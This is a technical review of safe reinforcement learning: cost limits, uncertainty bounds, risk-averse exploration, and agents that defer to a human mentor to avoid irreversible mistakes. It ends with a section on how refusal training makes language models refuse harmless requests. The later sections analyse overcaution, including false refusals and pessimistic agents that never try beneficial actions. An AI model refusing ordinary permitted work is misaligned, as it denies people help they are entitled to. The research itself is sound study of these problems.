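SOOPER limits the expected total cost of an episode, where cost measures harm such as hitting an obstacle. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the action and then handed over to the prior policy. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10. For a new action, the model predicts a further cost of 6, with a margin of 10 for uncertainty. The total is 26, so the prior policy takes over. If later data reduce the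 margin to 4, the total falls to 20 and the learner may take the action.

The learner plans in a simulation built from its own data. Any simulated action that would trigger a handover ends the episode, and the learner's final reward is a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from then on. This encourages the learner to look for higher-earning routes that avoid a handover. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain. Visiting these situations shrinks the margins and allows more actions.

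Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps within the cost limit in every episode with high probability, and that its average shortfall from the best policy within the limit approaches zero. This guarantee is stronger than SafeOpt's, whose comparison is restricted to a reachable set. The stronger result depends mainly on the assumption that, from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy. The prior policy could then take over at any point on the best route, so the learner can follow that route once the model is accurate enough.

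The assumption is plausible for a car whose prior policy is to drive slowly around obstacles. It is less plausible for a pendulum, where a gentle controller may not be able to bring a fast swing under control even though a more forceful one could. In that case the pessimistic estimate would stay high however much data the learner collected, and the forceful controller could remain excluded.

The team tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while a computer updated its controls 60 times a second. They repeated the training five times, each time starting from a policy developed in a simulator. By the end, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the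 starting policy had trained on, and no other method that did so performed clearly better.

These results show that a learner can greatly improve on a cautious policy without exceeding a cost limit. They do not show whether it can reach a separate safe region, because the car experiment had no known second region to find. The limit also applies to expected cost, so a single episode can go badly without breaking it, whereas SafeOpt and GoSafe are designed to avoid every failure.

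### Too strict in theory, too loose in use

All of these guarantees depend on correct uncertainty bounds. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined β, the number by which SafeOpt multiplies its uncertainty. In the theory, β is the sum of a norm that measures how irregular the unknown function is and a term that grows with the noise and the amount of data. β is often so large that the learner cannot certify anything beyond its starting set.

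As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had therefore set β by a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it at 2 for their drone, and Baumann and colleagues set it at 3 for the pendulum. The proofs of safety don't apply with these values.

To see whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the theoretical β is at least 10. Suppose a setting has an estimated margin of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With β = 2 the lower bound is 0.6 and the setting counts as safe, but with β = 10 it is −1 and the setting stays excluded.

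They drew 10,000 datasets from each function and checked whether the true function stayed within the bounds for β = 2. On average, the function crossed the bounds at one or more points in 27% of the datasets, although the rate varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 of the runs included at least one unsafe trial. The conditions were otherwise favourable, since the model had the right form and L was only 10% too high. The failure rate may be lower on easier problems, because the safety threshold in this test was just below the function's average value, which usually leaves much of the range unsafe.

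The absence of failures on real hardware is compatible with this criticism. If the 150 trials on the Franka arm were independent, zero failures would rule out a failure rate above about 2% per trial, with 95% confidence. That is useful evidence about one arm and one task, but it is much weaker than the near certainty that the theory offers. Sukhija and colleagues note that a higher β could have prevented the failures in their simulation but would have slowed learning, and that users have to choose β based on how much risk they can accept.

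Fiedler and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a newer formula for β that can be computed from the data and is less conservative than the usual one. It restores the proof of safety but still requires an upper limit on the norm, which engineers can seldom derive from what they know about a machine. The second is an algorithm called LoSBO, whose safety guarantee relies on the Lipschitz constant instead of a limit on the norm. In simulations it was safe and performed better than existing methods on several kinds of function.

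A limit on how fast a safety margin can change is easier for engineers to interpret than a norm, but they still have to know it before the first trial. Estimating it from the machine would take trials that already have to be safe.

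## Cost limits that stop a learner from trying the better path

Constrained reinforcement learning usually demands less than SafeOpt does. The learner may make mistakes along the way, but its final policy has to keep its total cost, the same measure of harm that SOOPER uses, under a limit. If J_R(π) is the average total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its average total cost, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

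where d is the cost limit.

A limit on average cost can allow rare disasters. A policy with a cost of 4 in every episode has the same average as one with a cost of 80 in one episode out of 20 and zero in the rest. Where disasters matter more than averages, engineers limit a tail-risk measure instead, usually the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. With that 5% cutoff, the first policy has a CVaR of 4 and the second has a CVaR of 80.

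### How a multiplier enforces the limit

The standard method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turns the limit into a penalty. The learner maximises

J_R(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ]

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each round of experience:

λ ← max { 0, λ + η [ J_C(π) − d ] }

The multiplier grows while the policy's cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 5 and three possible policies.

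| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 8 | 10 − 3λ |
| Slow route | 7 | 4 | 7 + λ |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 5λ |

The fast route scores highest while λ is below 0.75, the slow route between 0.75 and 1.75, and staying put above that.

The multiplier can overshoot because the policy takes time to respond. With η at 0.1, the fast route raises λ by 0.3 per update. If the robot needs ten updates to change its behaviour, λ reaches 3 and the robot stops moving. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe this lag as a known weakness of such methods, which behave unsafely while the multiplier is small and too cautiously once it is large. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced the swings by making the multiplier respond to the current violation's size and rate of change. Even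 without this change, the robot recovers, because staying put is 5 below the limit and so lowers λ by 0.5 per update. After three updates, the slow route scores highest again.

A wrong cost estimate can do more lasting damage. Suppose the robot has hardly tried the slow route and thinks it costs 6 instead of 4. Its score becomes 7 − λ, which beats the fast route only if λ is above 1.5 and beats staying put only if λ is below about 1.17. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so the robot switches between the fast route and staying put. Neither gives it new evidence about the slow route. In this example, any estimate above 5.6 has the same effect.

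### A maze with a guard

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar failure in a simulated maze called GuardedMaze. The agent loses a point for each of its first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal. A short path usually has a cost of 2, but in some episodes a guard is present and the cost rises to 20. The agent cannot see in advance whether the guard is there. A long path always has a cost of 4, and the cost limit is 5.

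If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which is within the limit. At 10%, the average is 3.8. But in both cases, the worst 5% of episodes on the short path all include the guard, so their average cost is 20. A limit on tail risk therefore forbids the short path and permits the long one.

McCarthy and colleagues ran each learner ten times at each guard probability. A learner with a limit on average cost took the short path every time, as it should. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which applies the multiplier to tail risk, found the long path in six of its ten runs at 15% and three at 10%. When it failed, it sometimes took neither path, which kept its costs low but never earned the reward for reaching the goal. The team infers that it overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored it too little, despite a small bonus they had placed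 in one corner to draw agents towards that path.

The maze comes from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which describes another way a learner can get stuck, even when none of its estimates are wrong. In this version, the guard's charge reduces the reward, and the learner tries to improve its worst 5% of episodes, so it learns from only the worst 20 of every 400. Early in training, up to 90% of episodes reach neither the guard nor the goal and get the same low score. The worst 20 then all have the same score, so the learner cannot tell which actions were better, and it discards any episode that happened to find the long path.

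Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that if a quarter of episodes are tied for the lowest score, the learner has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates. To fix this, they have it learn from all episodes at first, then gradually narrow to the worst ones. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) reports that in a similar maze the standard method still fails, while a method that also learns from the boundary of the worst group quickly settles on the long path.

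### Exploring as if the uncertain path were cheap

McCarthy and colleagues' remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), uses a separate exploration policy to collect data. Several neural networks estimate the tail cost of each action, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. The exploration policy subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the estimated cost and adds a multiple of a similar measure to the estimated reward.

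Suppose two networks estimate the tail cost of the long path at 5 and 8. The average is 6.5, which is over the limit. Each estimate is 1.5 from the average, and in the maze ORAC subtracts twice that, giving 3.5. This is within the limit, so the agent is more likely to try the long path and learn that its tail cost is 4. After the agent has met the guard a few times, both networks should estimate the short path's tail cost at near 20. Because the two estimates nearly agree, ORAC subtracts little, and the short path stays over the limit.

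ORAC also changes how much cost matters during exploration. It uses the weight

max { 0, λ − (d − optimistic cost) }

If λ is 2, the weight is 0.5 for the long path and 17 for the short one. The optimism affects only which actions the agent tries. ORAC trains its final policy on the ordinary tail-cost estimates and gradually reduces the extra exploration to zero.

ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the guard at 15% and in eight of ten at 10%. That is 18 runs out of 20, compared with 9 for WCSAC, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. But ORAC relies on the networks disagreeing. If they all overestimate a cost by the same amount, ORAC has no uncertainty to subtract and the path can stay excluded.

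The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks. In a simulation of a building's energy use during random power cuts, ORAC improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299, with a tail cost of 703, below the limit of 720. On two navigation tasks it earned about as much as WCSAC. ORAC aims for a safe final policy but doesn't guarantee safety while it explores.

### When costs look too low

Learners can also underestimate costs, and optimism then makes matters worse. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why learners underestimate. Suppose two actions both cost 6, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. A learner trying to reduce its costs picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 4 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, so on average the learner expects a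 cost of 5 rather than 6.

Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two common methods with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in several tasks. As a result, dangerous actions with high rewards looked safe, and the learners broke the limit during training.

Both errors can occur in the same learner, but the overestimates tend to last longer because of the hot stove effect. Gao and colleagues measured costs under the policy in use, so their results give little information about paths the policy avoided.

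Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) stores states where the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. The extra cost grows when the estimates are below the observed costs and shrinks when they are above. MICE greatly reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the other methods. Adding a fixed amount everywhere instead lowered reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so extra caution doesn't reliably make the agent safer.

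The proof that MICE's estimates converge to the true costs assumes that the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A learner that has stopped trying a path violates this assumption.

### Limiting the cost of exploration

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, keep ORAC's optimism but limit the harm that exploration is expected to cause. Their method, COX-Q, first chooses a direction in which to change the current action. If the expected cost is within the limit, it moves towards higher estimated reward. If not, it looks for a change that is expected to lower the cost without lowering the reward.

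COX-Q then sets the size of its step. Suppose the limit is 10, the current action has an expected cost of 7, and a full step would add 6. COX-Q takes half a step, which brings the expected cost to 10. It also shortens later steps if recent costs have been above the limit.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, where a car timed out if it took more than 60 seconds to reach its goal. In 2,000 test drives that involved overtaking, a version of ORAC timed out 887 times and COX-Q never did. ORAC collided 97 times and COX-Q 99 times, so ORAC's greater caution about overtaking made it almost no safer. COX-Q also had about half as many collisions and off-road incidents during training, 1,665 against 3,215. These figures come from a single training run for each method. The cost limit was nearly zero and the cars exceeded it throughout training, so this experiment shows that COX-Q reduced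 harm but not that it kept to a limit. It mostly kept to the limit in simpler tests where robots had to stay below a set speed.

The step limit works only if the cost estimates are accurate. If COX-Q estimated the cost of the action in the example as 4 instead of 7, it would take the full step, and the true cost would be 13. In navigation tasks where the agent seldom met an obstacle, COX-Q underestimated costs early in training and exceeded the limit. Its exploration method also made little difference in these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated costs are the main problem in such tasks.

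### The price of the limit and the price of excess caution

A safe policy often earns less than an unconstrained one, and some of that loss may be unavoidable. The total loss has two parts:

unconstrained reward − learner's reward = (unconstrained reward − best permitted reward) + (best permitted reward − learner's reward)

Even a perfect learner loses some reward under a cost limit, but any further loss is avoidable. In GuardedMaze, suppose the short path takes 12 steps and the long one 24. Ignoring the corner bonus, the short path earns 4 points and the long path −8, while an agent that never reaches the goal gets −32. The limit rules out the short path, which lowers the best possible score by 12 points, and an agent that takes neither path loses another 24.

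The best permitted policy is rarely known, but a person can sometimes supply a good one. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained learners that observed rewards but not costs. The learners also had 40 recordings of people using a keyboard to do each task safely. In one task, a simulated robot had to circle a point without crossing a boundary.

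| | Reward | Cost | Share of unconstrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learner | 58.81 | 392.20 | 100% |
| Human operators | 24.28 | 0 | 41% |
| SafeQIL (the new method) | 27.06 | 29.28 | 46% |
| SAC-GAIL | 11.89 | 33.95 | 20% |
| ICRL | 8.21 | 34.07 | 14% |

SAC-GAIL, which imitates the recordings, and ICRL, which infers constraints from them, both cut the cost by about 91%, but they lost 46.9 and 50.6 points of reward respectively. The human operators earned 24.28 with no cost, so meeting the limit requires giving up at most 34.5 points. At least 12.4 points of SAC-GAIL's loss and 16.1 of ICRL's were therefore avoidable. SafeQIL earned more than the operators at a lower cost than either method, which raises these minimums to 15.2 and 18.9, about a third of each loss. The rest may be unavoidable under the limit, or there may be a better policy that nobody has found.

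ICRL is overly cautious partly because it judges a route's safety by multiplying together the estimated chances that each step is safe. If each step of a 500-step route has a 99% chance of being safe, the whole route gets less than 1%. SafeQIL avoids this by judging each state separately, so one unfamiliar step doesn't make everything after it count as unsafe.

Caution does not explain all of the avoidable loss. ICRL and SAC-GAIL still caused harm that the operators avoided, so they had also learned the task badly. Results varied widely between the three training runs, especially for ICRL. Ordinary training settings can also matter a lot. In a block-pushing robot task in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), reducing how far the policy could change in each update raised the reward of three safe methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

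Comparing safe learners at the same cost gives a clearer test of excess caution. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a simulated drone with several fixed multipliers. The two largest both brought its cost to zero, but the larger of them reduced the reward from 0.47 to 0.39 with no measured gain in safety.

Unused cost allowance can also be a sign that a learner is too cautious. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' hardest tasks, a walking robot trained directly under the limit stayed well below it and earned little reward. Robots that first trained without a limit used more of the allowance and earned more. But a low cost doesn't prove excess caution. In an easier version of the task, even an unconstrained learner stayed within the limit, so the limit wasn't restricting its behaviour.

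Comparing a safe learner with an unconstrained one can understate how much reward the safe learner misses. In another of Papadopoulos and Vouros's tasks, where a car pushes an object, the unconstrained learner earned a reward of 1.50 at a cost of 245, while the human operators earned 7.46 at zero cost. A safe learner that matched the unconstrained learner's reward would have seemed to lose nothing, but it would have earned only about a fifth of the operators' reward.

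## Irreversible mistakes and agents that ask for help

A learner that breaks a cost limit during training can start another episode, but after some mistakes it can't start again. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the agent receives no reward from then on, whatever it does. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the action that gives the reward in one version of the problem leads to the trap in the other.

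### Why an agent that tries everything does not survive

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. An agent has this guarantee if, in any environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. The guarantee is weak in one respect. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself on its first step meets the definition, because no policy could do better from there.

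Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, an agent with this guarantee is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction, and for an advanced machine in the real world, that would be a huge loss of ability. The proof assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

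Suppose the agent tries some course of action 50 times and then never again, even though it could. In another possible environment, everything is the same up to the 50th try, but the 51st brings maximal reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it would stop at 50 there too and miss the reward. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every environment therefore has to keep trying every course of action. If a course of action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

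The theorem doesn't specify how soon this happens, and it applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. But under the theorem, an agent built to survive has to leave some things untried, and it may be wrong to avoid some of them. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out on something valuable.

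An agent that only maximises its expected reward may also stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance the moment never comes. The agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should try it. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up on the action for good. If the action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent gets half the reward it could have had from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

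### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor (a person or trusted policy) choose its action. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the world or the mentor's policy. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

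Mentee, an agent that sometimes defers to a mentor, was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, rewards and traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on about 6.7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor because it learned where the rewards were and went back to them. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

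Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other actions lack this protection. If it wrongly concludes that an action is good, it can take that action without asking its mentor and end up in a trap.

### An agent that avoids anything unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) added caution to those other actions. Its agent updates the probabilities of a list of possible world models as it gathers evidence. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. This resembles pessimism in offline learning, except that the agent can ask a mentor for help.

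To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

The first guarantee is like Mentee's. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and it asks for help less and less often. This holds only if the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers, and actual rewards stay above some small positive minimum.

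The second guarantee concerns any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. With high probability, the agent will not be the first to cause it, even if nobody has described the event to the agent or knows how to. The event has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to one particular model. This model matches the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

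If w is one in a million, an agent with β at 99% has no guarantee, because the formula gives 10,000 as the upper limit on a probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. To bring the limit down to 1%, β would have to be 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that many wrong models drop out and w rises. If w reached one in a thousand, a β of 99.999% would be enough.

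### Why a beneficial first can stay forbidden

The second guarantee can apply to good events as well as bad ones. Its proof relies on the agent imagining that the event ends all reward, which the agent can do as easily for a medical breakthrough as for an explosion.

Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 and a new one would give 0.9. The agent assigns 99% probability to the correct model and 1% to a model in which the new action leads to zero reward forever. The new action's expected reward is about 0.89. With β at 95%, the agent considers only the correct model and takes the new action. With β at 99.5%, it considers both models. The new action's worst-case value is then zero, so the agent takes the familiar action.

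Further experience with the familiar action will not change this. Both models make the same predictions until somebody takes the new action, so their probabilities stay at 99 to 1 even after a million steps. The agent can get evidence to distinguish them only from its mentor. If the mentor takes the new action and the reward continues, the agent can rule out the second model and start using the action itself. If the mentor never takes it, the agent gradually stops asking, and the good action stays excluded.

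The agent can still earn more than its mentor. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads pays 1, tails pays 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. They prove that the agent, however pessimistic, chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. But they also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided its models can identify such actions. If a third option paid more than heads but the mentor never chose it, such an agent would very likely never choose it either.

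Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with a human mentor to outperform the mentor, because people often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. However, the guarantee against unprecedented events may require far more pessimism. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would almost certainly be less likely to outperform a human, and would need more observations before it started to act. He was unsure how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism it needed.

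*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies a similar idea to the KL penalty, which keeps a trained model close to a reference model. If the reference model is an ordinary imitation of a trusted person, the penalty roughly means "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The paper recommends a pessimistic imitation, which very probably gives no action a higher probability than the person would, and which asks for help with whatever probability it hasn't assigned to actions. The rule then becomes "Don't do anything I might never do". This can also exclude things the person does occasionally. If uncertainty about a rare action leads the imitation to give it a probability of zero, no reward can make the trained model take it, because training under the penalty can only multiply the original probability.

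### A mentor who sometimes shows the best action

Kosoy proves a stronger result, which compares the agent with the best possible policy. The agent's regret is the expected reward of following that policy from the start minus the agent's own expected reward, so falling into a trap counts fully against the agent. As the agent plans further ahead, its average regret per step approaches zero, and it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

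The mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor, must never enter a trap, and in every situation it must take a best action with probability above some fixed ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. If every action is safe, even an advisor that picks at random meets both conditions.

The agent takes an action by itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Such an action is safe because the advisor never enters traps. If the advisor takes the best action 1% of the time, the agent has to ask roughly 100 times in the same situation to see it once. If the advisor is too cautious ever to take it, that probability, ε, is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The result also requires a finite number of situations, actions and hypotheses.

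### Small risks that add up

An agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore assumed that a mentor's choice in one situation is informative about similar ones. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′, they assume that

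|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L |x − x′|

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds little risk, and L limits how quickly that risk can grow as the situations become less similar. This is called local generalisation. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of its chances in each round. Its regret is the mentor's chance, calculated the same way for the same situations, minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the expected total regret to approach zero as T grows, because a small average risk per round can still make a catastrophe almost certain over many rounds.

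The paper's first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is safe and the agent almost certainly is not. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, with situations spread evenly and L equal to 1. The agent asks 1,000 times, so at least 9,000 sections remain unknown. It guesses wrong in half of the rounds that fall in those sections, making at least 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average chance is half that. But the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000, while the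 mentor is certain to avoid one.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The result changes if the mentor's policy follows a pattern the agent can learn. Suppose a driver brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. If the driver brakes at 12 metres but not at 15, the agent needs to ask only about distances in between. Learning theorists measure the complexity of a set of policies by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of actions. The VC dimension of the braking rule is 1, since no such driver brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. In the negative example, it equals the number of sections, which grows with T.

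Plaut and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, both the regret and the share of rounds with a query approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. The same holds when an adversary chooses the situations, if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite. When n numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds with a query like T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

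The algorithm gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor and proposes an action using these weights. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the current situation is not close enough to any earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. The weighting and random questions keep the number of mistakes low, while asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

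### Earning rewards without a reset

Avoiding catastrophe is rarely the only goal. A self-driving car could avoid crashes by never moving, but it also has to take its passengers somewhere. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to an agent that has to earn rewards in a world that never resets and where its actions affect what happens next. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and act separately. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and the agent falls into a trap that gives none, the regret keeps growing.

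The paper illustrates local generalisation with X-ray images, in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. Suppose L is 0.05 per millimetre and the agent treats spots within 0.2 mm of each other as familiar. If the mentor has dealt with a 3 mm spot, the agent can apply the same decision to a 3.1 mm spot, which adds at most 0.005 to the risk, but it has to ask the mentor about a 3.5 mm spot. Each mistake on a familiar spot adds at most 0.01, so ten mistakes add at most 0.1. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of similarity other than size in millimetres, one that places the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart.

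A smaller distance makes mistakes less serious but requires more questions. Halving the distance can double the questions about unfamiliar cases when one number describes each case, and multiply them by about 1,000 when ten numbers do.

The main step in the proof shows that an algorithm guaranteed to add little risk in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in this one. If each step's reward is at most 1 and the algorithm adds at most 0.001 to the risk over 10,000 steps, its total regret is at most about 10. With the distance chosen to suit T, the total regret and the number of queries both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so both approach zero as a share of T, but extremely slowly for large n. With ten numbers per situation, halving the share of queries takes a period about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as "only barely sublinear"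 and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure distances perfectly, and reliably recognising unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

### Matching the mentor is not the same as doing well

The guarantees use different standards of comparison.

| Result | Agent compared with | Condition on the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic optimality (Cohen and colleagues) | Best policy from the agent's current position | No mentor |
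| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Safe enough to explore |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Does not cause the catastrophe itself |
| Delegative learning (Kosoy) | Best policy from the start | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes a best action |
| Avoiding catastrophe (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the same situations | Almost always safe, or the guarantee means little |
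| Rewards without resets (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | Mentor's total reward from the same start | Earns well, or the guarantee means little |

Comparisons between the agent and its mentor that start from the agent's current position don't count earlier losses. An agent already in a trap still matches its mentor, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore relies on its second guarantee to keep it out of traps.

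When regret is measured against a mentor's performance, an agent can have zero regret and still miss a much better policy. Suppose a mentor drives at 30 km/h on a road where 50 would be just as safe. An agent that always drives at 30 meets both of Plaut and colleagues' standards perfectly. The guarantees would allow it to do better, but the algorithms cannot discover how, because they ignore rewards and learn only from the mentor's choices. Mentee and the pessimistic agent do learn from rewards, so they can improve on a mentor who chooses badly among familiar actions.

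### Costly, fallible and overcautious mentors

A mentor's time costs money, and the theorems give little idea of how much of it an agent would need. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent asks for help less and less often, but not how quickly the requests decline. Plaut and colleagues do give rates, but when a situation takes many numbers to describe, those rates are too slow to be reassuring.

A careless mentor can make a guarantee worthless. If a mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, its chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds is about 0.004%. An agent that is certain to fail therefore has a regret of only 0.00004. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. Cohen and Hutter's second guarantee likewise covers only the agent's own actions, so an accident caused by the mentor does not violate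 it.

An overcautious mentor causes the opposite problem. If the mentor overtakes slow vehicles at one in 200 opportunities, an agent that asks for help at 100 opportunities has about a 39% chance of seeing the mentor overtake at least once. It will never see this from a mentor who never overtakes, however often it asks. The mentor may also have learned this caution from one-sided feedback, for example by giving up overtaking after one frightening attempt, and the agent would then wrongly reject overtaking too.

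A developer could instead let the agent propose actions and have the mentor veto the dangerous ones. The agent could then try things the mentor would never have thought of, as long as the mentor can tell they are safe. Cohen and colleagues prefer this arrangement when the mentor can recognise danger, because it interrupts the agent less, but they doubt that mentors always can. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might approve it if an agent proposed it.

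An agent needs a mentor less where engineers can make its mistakes survivable. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. The child can then learn from mistakes directly, including the mistake of being too cautious.

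## How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

An agent with an overcautious mentor copies the mentor's caution. A language model learns much of its caution from written examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. This refusal training makes the model refuse most harmful requests, but it also causes false refusals, in which the model refuses a request it should have answered. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after such training, refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

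### From examples to a boundary

Developers usually mix the refusals with ordinary requests and helpful answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make these responses more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

α Σ −ln p(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) Σ −ln p(answer | ordinary request)

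Each term grows as the model gives the desired response a lower probability, from about 0.1 at 90% to about 4.6 at 1%. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. At α = 1 only the refusals count, so nothing in the training discourages the model from refusing everything.

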